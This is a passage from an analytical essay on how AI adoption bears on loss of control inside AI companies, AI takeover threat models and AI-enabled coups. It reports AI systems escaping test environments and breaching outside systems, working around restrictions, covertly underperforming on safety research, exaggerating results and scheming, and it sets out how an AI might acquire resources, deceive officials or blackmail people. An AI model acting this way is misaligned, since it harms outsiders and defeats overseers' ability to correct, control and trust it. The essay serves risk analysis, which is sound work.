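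The AI Futures Project's broader claim, that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, is better supported than the project's numbers. Lazer and colleagues' finding that 9% of workers account for most of the time saved is at least consistent with that claim. But heavy users are not necessarily powerful, and none of these surveys can identify the few officials whose occasional use might matter most.

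### Who is ahead and who is behind

AI use varies widely between sectors, whether one counts employees or firms. The first column below gives Gallup's figures for employees, as reported by The HR Digest. The second gives the Census survey's figures for firms, taken from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) for May and from Kent Applied for October.

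| Sector | Employees using AI at work, late 2025 | Firms using AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (Gallup) or information (Census) | 77% | 39.7% (May) |
| Finance | 64% | 33.9% (May) |
| Health care | 41% | 27.6% (October) |
| Retail | 33% | about 14% (May) |

AI adoption among health care firms is slightly above the national average of 24.6%, which is surprising given the sector's reputation for caution. The sector may still be cautious, because the Census category covers social assistance and small clinics as well as hospitals, and a clinic that uses AI to write up appointments counts as an adopter even if it would never let AI choose a treatment.

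Programming is further along. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI already wrote 30% of the company's code. Among workers in general, only 16% of AI users mention using it for coding, but those who do are among the most likely to say that it makes them more productive. Scientists may be catching up. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* shows the share of their work hours assisted by AI rising from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then falling to 10.1% in the second. The series is volatile, as one would expect for a small occupation.

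The AI Futures Project cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. A year later, Gallup found that only 30% of all American workers used it that often. Either government offices were far ahead of the rest of the economy or, more likely, the 2025 survey reached people who were unusually keen on AI.

The armed forces are among the institutions that matter most, because several of these threats depend on which decisions they hand over to AI. Their use of AI is also the hardest to assess. None of the surveys here measures it separately, and the Pentagon contracts mentioned earlier do not show which decisions the department has handed over.

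Driverless cars show that AI can spread slowly in the physical world and still make progress. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. By November 2026 its cars were giving over half a million rides a week in American cities, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of all car journeys, and the company had paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide after several cars entered a stretch of road closed for construction.

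### Capability has run ahead of use

In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Meanwhile, American workers most commonly used AI for writing, editing and looking things up.

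The contrast is good evidence that adoption can lag behind capability. Most people could do far more with the models they already have. Adoption is therefore the main limit on any threat that needs wide use and that today's models could already carry out.

But proving theorems and doing a job are different capabilities. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, whereas nobody can check a negotiation or a medical decision as conclusively. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still needs supervision and cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. If he is right, both weaknesses in the models and institutional caution are delaying adoption, which could speed up abruptly once developers fix those weaknesses.

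AI can have deep effects even when most of the economy makes only shallow use of it. The proof took one mathematician and one company's model, which is too few users to show up in any adoption survey.

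## Can loss of control happen inside the company that builds the model?

A company loses control of an AI system when its staff can no longer tell what the system is doing, correct it or shut it down. This could happen before the system has any customers. It would be catastrophic only if the system were far more capable than today's. The usual explanation of how a company could build such a system in private is that it uses AI to build better AI.

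### Why companies use their strongest models first

Internal deployment, or lab-internal use, comes before release because a company has to run a model to test it, and once the model is running, staff can put it to work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the few public examples of how long this stage lasts. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, its speech generator, more than a year before making it available. More recently, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before release.

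The same report, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two reasons to expect longer gaps. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers an AI company has, so a model that can do their job may be worth more inside the company than on the market. Selling the model would also let competitors use it. The company Safe Superintelligence has said its first product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests the public would never see the models leading up to it.

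So far the gap does not seem to be growing. Customers' money helps pay for the next model, which gives companies a strong reason to release the current one.

The internal version may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. An internal model may be able to read and change the company's code, including the code that trains its successor. Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what access companies gave their models in early 2025, so this part of their report describes what is plausible.

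### How AI research could lead to a loss of control

The threat model starts with a company delegating ordinary research work to AI agents, which it can do one job at a time. The jobs are to think of a change to the model, write the code, test it in a small experiment, interpret the result and decide whether to include the change in the next large training run. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate them all could gain a decisive advantage, so each company has an incentive to take people out of the process.

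If AI does research that produces AI better at research, capability may then rise quickly. Whether it does depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and takes four months to double the efficiency of its own software. The same chips can then do twice as much research, but the next doubling also needs more research because the easy improvements have already been made. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 18 months and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If each takes 25% more time, ten doublings take 11 years.

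*AI 2027* assumes the faster case. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, does not release its second generation of agents, and by spring 2027 it has 200,000 copies of the third generation writing code. Those copies speed up the company's algorithmic progress only about fourfold, because they share a limited supply of chips for experiments. By September, the fourth generation, Agent-4, makes about a year of progress every week.

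In the next step, one of these models has goals its developers did not intend. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, so a model can learn to care about the score, or about something else that happened to accompany high scores. Stix and colleagues are most worried about "scheming", in which a model hides such goals and pursues them strategically. A scheming model that does AI research would already be choosing training data, writing training code and perhaps checking the safety of the next model. It wouldn't need to break out of anything, because the company would have given it that access on purpose.

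In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to design its successor, and Agent-4 plans to make the successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. The one odd clue staff have beforehand is that Agent-4's work on some safety problems gets better when they disrupt it with random noise, as though it had been putting effort into doing that work badly.

Finally, people outside the company do not know what is happening inside it. In the scenario, the public finds out from a leaked memo in October 2027, after Agent-4 has been at work for weeks. Outside evaluators could help, but they usually get involved late. In January 2025, METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before their staff start using a model widely.

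The usual arrangement is still much weaker than that. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR did at least ask the right question, whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research or was about to. New reporting laws may lead companies to disclose more. Secrecy would also help an insider misuse the model to gain power, but a person would still control the model in that case.

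### Why the process might stall

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI did 80% of the work on a project ten times as fast and left the remaining 20% unchanged, the project would finish about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its 80% instantly, the speed-up would still be only fivefold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly says that the company's researchers will spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that AI does worst, and that the supply of computing power also limits progress.

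The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, objects that most benchmarks of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily checked results. Much real research has no score to improve. In the study behind the article, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

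Narayanan and Kapoor expect powerful AI to develop as self-driving cars did, in which case the need for real-world data could be another limit. This seems right for medicine or management, but less so for AI research, most of which takes place on computers and gives results within hours or weeks. A company could therefore end up with a system that is superb at AI research and mediocre at most other things. Such a system could shape its successors, but it might not be much of a threat to anyone outside the company.

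Narayanan and Kapoor's deepest objection concerns power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans gained theirs mostly from technology and institutions, since human brains have hardly changed. Many limits on what an AI could achieve are outside the AI, so it would still face them even after rewriting its own code a thousand times. Elections and wars are hard to predict partly because they depend on chance, and people resist being talked into things that harm them. A clinical trial can't finish until the disease has had time to respond to treatment.

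I see no way for self-improvement to get around some of those limits, and the argument is a good reason to doubt that a system could go straight from a data centre to ruling the world.

It is a weaker reason to expect the company to stay in control, because the environment inside the company is mostly computers, and the company itself would have given the system power over them.

### How much AI research AI already does

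By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). At OpenAI, agents worked fewer total hours than the research staff until June. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. The median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

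These figures measure activity, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these categories and found that all six grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

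OpenAI's agents are quickly becoming able to do more research without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Small gains on single tasks can produce large gains on whole projects. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, each independent of the others, agents would have finished it unaided about 0.06% of the time in March and 2% of the time in October. That is a 32-fold increase, though they would still nearly always need a person.

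*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on judgement, as opposed to coding. It compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. The study included 24 experts, at least two per problem, and measured the models against the best human attempt at each.

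The main measure is how much computing time a participant needs to reach a given score. A model that gets there in 10 hours when the expert took 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. At the new rate, six weeks of internal use before release covers about as much improvement as six months did at the old rate, so a shorter gap does not necessarily leave the public better informed.

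But the models' final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The models are getting much faster at matching a good researcher's results, but are improving more slowly at surpassing them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

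An AI labeller also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found only components that already existed in the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent much.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder test. They asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck, and their write-ups made the results look more original and useful than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in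 training did better, but still fell short of it.

This covers only one invention, so it is weak evidence about research in general. But it is consistent with *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people later published in four fields. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a field was taking, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. A brilliant idea that no human had would score nothing on this measure, but there is little evidence elsewhere that the agents had many such ideas.

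Both findings could be true, because the same models could already be better than experts at improving a score someone has defined and still be poor at inventing methods. The main question is how far a company can get with the first ability alone. Many advances in AI have come from accumulating small improvements, which supports the AI 2027 view. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their trend may slow if further progress needs deeper ideas. When they put the trend into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that results from one chip carry over to a company with an enormous number of chips.

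The newest models are also improving faster than the tests used to measure them. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, so it may understate what companies have internally.

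### What has already gone wrong

In July 2026, two models escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and the more capable model had no customers.

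OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the service it used for training, and it paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks, which is evidence that the company could still intervene. A later intervention was less reassuring because it restricted the company's most worrying model without slowing research very much. In August, after signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it, and the computing power going to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Staff moved most of that work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

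In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

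These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, and that the people affected may not find out for months. None of them shows a model with a long-term plan. An agent that works around an obstacle to finish its task is over-persistent, but it may have no aims beyond the task.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is closer to the threat model because it concerns research that could shape later systems. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities research, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

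Astra's behavior is uncomfortably similar to Agent-4's, but the likely motive is different. Astra's poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. There is no sign that Astra was trying to give a successor its own goals. But the practical problem for the company is similar. It relied on a model for safety research and got worse research than the model could do, and its monitoring mostly missed this.

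METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

### Leaks from laboratories

Other technologies have killed people without anyone adopting them. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

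The 1977 influenza pandemic did far more damage, but its origin is disputed. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950 and had not circulated since 1957, which is very hard to explain unless someone had kept it in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory, but Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, think a vaccine trial that went wrong is more likely. In either case, a few people handling the virus would have been enough to start a pandemic.

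These cases support two parts of the threat model: that a single institution can endanger people who have never used its work, and that it may hide the fact for years. They are poor guides to what would happen after a model escapes. The influenza virus spread because human bodies copied it, whereas a large AI model needs expensive chips and electricity, which somebody owns and can switch off. But a capable model might detect that people are looking for it, which a virus cannot do. Soviet scientists also knew that anthrax was deadly before they grew it, while AI companies often learn what a model can do only by using it.

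### What the process needs from outside

A company can automate its research, train a more capable model, fail to notice that the model has the wrong goals, and let that model shape its successor, all without any outside users. Having no users also makes the process easier to keep secret. The company does need chips, electricity and money from outsiders, and selling current models is one way to raise the money, so weak demand could delay the process. But investors could provide the money instead, and none of these suppliers or investors has to rely on AI.

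AI already does a large share of the work inside the leading companies, and some models have got round restrictions or quietly done poor work. There is no evidence yet of research that runs without people, or of a model that has passed hidden goals on to its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. If it arrives, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not prevent a company from losing control of its own systems, though it could greatly affect whether those systems could then gain control of anything else.

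## How much of the outside world must use AI before a takeover can succeed?

To take over, an AI that had escaped its developer's control would still need lasting power over people who have armies and police and can shut down its data centres. Some accounts of how it could get that power begin after AI has taken on most of the world's work, while others begin with a single program that has no users.

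### What the AI would still need

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works through the practical requirements for a takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers an AI that makes plans, understands what power would do for it, and outperforms the best humans at some important tasks, such as science or hacking. It need not be good at everything, and it can be better than humans while still being far from all-powerful.

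An AI attempting a takeover would try to get money, as well as computing power to run more copies of itself and perhaps train better ones. It could get both without anyone adopting it, by renting chips under a false name, selling services online or stealing. Wide use of AI would probably make this easier to hide, because one more customer renting a few thousand chips looks less odd when every large company does the same. The AI could also break into other people's computers, but its success would depend on the defences at the time, which may be much better than today's.

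Acting in the physical world is harder. An AI could control automated factories, laboratories, vehicles and weapons much more easily than ones that need human workers. Without automation, it would need people to act for it. It could pay, persuade, deceive or blackmail them, but any of them could go to the police.

The AI also has to keep its own hardware running, and chips break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled most of the restarts, but somebody had to replace the failed parts, and a factory had to make the replacements. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and depends on suppliers in many countries. An AI that took over tomorrow would rely for years on the people who do this work.

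### What counts as deployment

Carlsmith's argument for taking the risk seriously includes the premise that people will deploy some unsafe AI systems. It holds that people will have strong incentives to build capable AI that makes plans, and that it may be much easier to make such systems useful than to make sure they would never seek power against human wishes. Some of the unsafe systems people deploy will then seek power, the argument goes, perhaps successfully enough to disempower nearly everyone permanently.

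Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves the laboratory for a position of real-world influence, even if its influence consists only of people following its instructions. A model that a defence minister consults every morning would qualify. This definition is stricter than making a model available, because it would exclude a model that anyone can download but nobody listens to.

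Carlsmith expects people to put AI in positions from which it could seize power, because it will be useful there. Suppose scientists had bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which would design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food. Even if everyone knew that the chimps might seize power if they could, somebody would use them to win a Senate race, and rivals who refused to use them would lose.

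The number of developers also matters, because one careless developer may be enough. In a hypothetical example, if 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%.

Carlsmith also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a test environment and gains influence that nobody gave it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did something like this on a small scale. The premise therefore does not require a minimum number of users.

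A takeover attempt can fail if it is caught early. A laboratory that catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to remove. Carlsmith considers humanity's position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems are seeking power and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth, which would require very wide use of AI. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on such wide use, but the path that worries Carlsmith most is one in which more and more people choose to deploy these systems.

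### Systems in wide use that fail together

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes the takeover that needs the most adoption. One of the post's two scenarios is a slower loss of human influence. In the other, which ends abruptly, AI systems run companies, provide health care, advise governments and serve in the armed forces, though nobody understands how they work internally. Some of them seek influence because doing so happened to produce behaviour that training rewarded.

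The first failures are small, such as an automated company that takes its money and disappears, or a law enforcement system that seizes resources and tries to stop people from decommissioning it. People fix these problems, but automation keeps spreading until society could no longer recover if many systems failed at once. After that, a system that seeks influence has much less reason to behave, because switching it off would do too much harm. A war or a serious cyberattack then leads a few systems to misbehave openly, which worsens the crisis and causes more systems to do the same.

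In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers had missed the military side. He argued that any effective army would by then consist of robots, so an AI that broke with humanity would have force that people could not overcome. Christiano agreed that controlling the military was central, but he expected the failure to come before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a straightforward war. For example, generals might give an order and find that nothing happens. The scenario therefore requires armed forces that can't function without AI, but they don't have to be fully robotic.

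Slow adoption would delay this variant more than any other. Most work is still done without AI, so the economy could almost certainly survive losing it. A slower rollout would also help because, according to Christiano in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment.

Once dependence sets in, however, it may be very hard to reverse. This is the main point of *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay compares two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that checks every recommendation, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money, so competition rewards whoever hands over the most control.

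Switching the AI off also does more harm every year. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and would save 100 without it, giving up the AI means 100 more deaths a week. The essay describes how, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. Christiano goes further in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that after people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose undoing the change.

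The investment example makes the handover look faster than it usually is. Trading results arrive within hours, so it is soon obvious which firm is doing better. A firm that lets AI approve bridge designs might not discover a mistake for decades, and its customers and insurers know this. The essay also claims that people immediately plug the best system into anything that makes money, which is hard to reconcile with how little of their work most firms have handed over so far. Its explanation of why people would not reverse the handover is much more convincing than its account of the timing.

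### Governments, armies and new factories

*AI 2027* describes a takeover that requires less of society to adopt AI. In the branch of the scenario that ends in takeover, the leading company's AI becomes an adviser to the American government and military, which fear falling behind China. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI can direct construction without the usual regulatory delays. Manufacturers convert car factories to make robots, and output climbs towards about a million a month in 2028. The AI turns on humanity only in 2030, when its robots can run the economy without people. The public also uses AI, but the scenario depends much less on that.

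The robots are the hardest part of the scenario to believe. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, fewer than two for every hundred manufacturing workers. Factories installed about 542,000 that year, or 45,000 a month. The scenario's rate of a million a month would be 22 times that, and most of its robots would have to be far more versatile than today's industrial robots, which are mainly arms that repeat a few movements in a space designed around them.

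Some factories already run with almost nobody inside. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years used robots to build other robots, reportedly leaving them unsupervised for up to a month. But people designed the production line and still deliver materials and repair what breaks. Fanuc's robots also make a narrow range of products, and a factory whose products kept changing would be much harder to run with so few people. The slow progress of driverless cars also suggests that automation is harder when conditions vary.

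Better software could speed this up, and a determined government can build factories quickly. With wartime priority and tens of thousands of workers, Ford took roughly three years to go from breaking ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 to making about one plane an hour in 1944. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers than office work, especially if AI needs new robots and refitted factories, but thinks they can be overcome when AI can help with both the engineering and the bureaucracy. This is plausible, but a timetable of one or two years still looks very optimistic.

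Slow adoption by ordinary firms would barely delay this variant, but slow adoption by the armed forces or slow factory construction would delay it, probably by several years. However, a small number of officials make the military decisions, and a crisis could change their minds in a week. This kind of takeover might also be limited to some countries. Shulman imagines a world in which AI has taken over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI and robots remain under human control.

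### Takeover before the economy speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that people should not expect faster economic growth to warn them of a takeover. Growth speeds up only after firms have used a technology widely, which requires them to build and test new products and construct factories. Gaining political influence may take different skills and less time. If the first AI clever enough to guide a political faction cost a million dollars a day to run, it would be far too expensive to replace accountants, but a government could easily afford the $365 million a year.

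The AI would only have to reach a point after which nobody could stop it, and it could do so before ruling openly. If its safety training had failed, it might only need to convince officials that the training had worked, when many respected people were already saying so. Kokotajlo accepts that a takeover could also come years after growth speeds up. He claims that takeover and faster growth have different causes and could be far apart in either order.

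The main historical evidence on this question is the European conquests of the 16th century, which Kokotajlo describes in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European troops. All three conquests happened well before world economic growth picked up noticeably in the 19th century.

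None of the three conquistadors had overwhelming technology. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks their skill at strategy and diplomacy compensated for this. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he suggests that a takeover is a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. It can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage over its rivals, without any miraculous weapons.

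### How well the precedents hold up

Cortés's army in the final assault on the Aztec capital included about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1% of their own side. Local allies supplied most of the troops in the Spanish conquests generally, according to *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook. The Tlaxcalans, who fought alongside Cortés, had their own reasons for wanting to destroy the city.

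This fits Kokotajlo's model well, but it also shows how much outside help the model requires. Cortés didn't need anyone in Mexico to depend on him when he arrived, but within two years he needed tens of thousands of people to join him. An AI following the same course could begin with no users, but it would have to recruit them along the way, and they might not understand what they were helping to bring about.

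The most serious objection is that disease helped the conquistadors. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his chosen successor before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle over the throne became a civil war. Smallpox also spread through Mexico during Cortés's campaign. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century because Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

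Historians disagree about how much disease mattered. The textbook calls it perhaps the Europeans' most significant advantage. Hennessy, in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, also credits the invaders' military and diplomatic skill, their technology and the divisions among the societies they attacked. Kokotajlo's best counterexample is Afonso, who was helped by neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso wanted ports and didn't try to conquer the empires behind them. He also failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, which left a gap in his plan to control the region's trade.

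In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and deferring to powerful states they could not beat. A Times Higher Education review of his book *Empires of the Weak* notes that Europeans' trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of local powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires. If so, Kokotajlo's claim that Europe had become very hard to dislodge by 1700 is true of the Americas but doubtful for much of the rest of the world, where the decisive conquests came later.

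Many attempts also failed. Kokotajlo estimates that about six to twelve expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and starved. In Chile, the Mapuche fought off the Spanish and stayed independent until 1883, though their society was much smaller than the Inca empire. One common explanation is that they had no emperor to capture and no capital to occupy. If so, an invader, or an AI, may find it easier to take over a centralised state than a scattered population.

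The conquests are good evidence that a small group can gain control of a large society before the world economy changes much, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. The conquistadors were also human, so they could eat local food and recover from their wounds, whereas an AI would need chip factories to replace damaged hardware.

### Can an AI do without human industry?

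The strongest objection to a takeover that starts from almost nothing is that it would face physical limits. Science often needs laboratories, workers and experiments that take time however clever the scientist is. Weapons need materials and factories, which are hard to hide. An AI that destroyed the society around it would also destroy its own supply of electricity and spare parts.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes his team's study of an extreme case, whether an AI trying to kill every human could succeed. The team concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might come closer, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated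 themselves. The team also thought a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if the AI could get industry to produce them unnoticed.

An AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people. The last is furthest from today's technology. A takeover requires less, because an AI that ruled people could make them maintain its data centres.

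Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once an AI has control, it could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. That seems right, but it applies only after a takeover, and the difficulty is getting control in the first place. Waiting before a takeover is riskier, because the AI's developers could discover its plans or train a rival.

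An AI in hiding can't wait very long without human industry, because its chips would fail and it could not replace them. If it lost 10% of them every year, a rate made up for illustration, it would have about 35% left after ten years. Its owners would replace the chips if it kept looking useful, so waiting works best for an AI that people already want to keep running.

Hiring people gets around a lack of robots more directly. Someone who rents a warehouse or assembles a machine does not need to know who is paying. This seems realistic for small jobs, but much less so for building a chip industry or an army, where thousands of people would have to keep quiet or not notice. Persuasion on that scale would look more like founding a political movement, which can work in the open but takes time and attracts opponents.

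The AI could also wait for people to give it control of factories and weapons, but the takeover would then depend on adoption, so this route doesn't support the low-adoption argument. An AI with a great enough advantage in technology or persuasion might not need any adoption. Slow diffusion would not directly delay that takeover, since the AI could act as soon as it was capable enough. But it would have to be much more capable than an AI that people had already put in charge of a power grid, a government ministry and a few thousand robots.

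## Could a small group seize power with AI that few others use?

A general or the head of an AI company who wanted to rule a country would already have things that an escaped AI would have to acquire, such as money, staff and some legal authority. Such people have usually failed because they needed too many others to cooperate. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation by doing their work.

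The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Today's robots are nowhere near that. Better alignment would not remove the threat, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner would also obey an owner planning a coup. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that an AI with aims of its own might keep the power for itself.

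### How many people a coup needs

A coup can start with very few people. In September 1969, about seventy Libyan officers and soldiers overthrew the monarchy within hours, but they still needed the rest of the army to accept the coup, which it quickly did. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, provided they could keep other forces from intervening.

Even very powerful plotters can fail if troops don't go along. The eight leaders of the August 1991 Soviet coup attempt included the defence minister and the chairman of the KGB. But the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days. When French generals seized Algiers in 1961, President de Gaulle went on the radio to forbid soldiers to obey them, and many of the conscripts who heard him on their transistor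 radios did as he asked.

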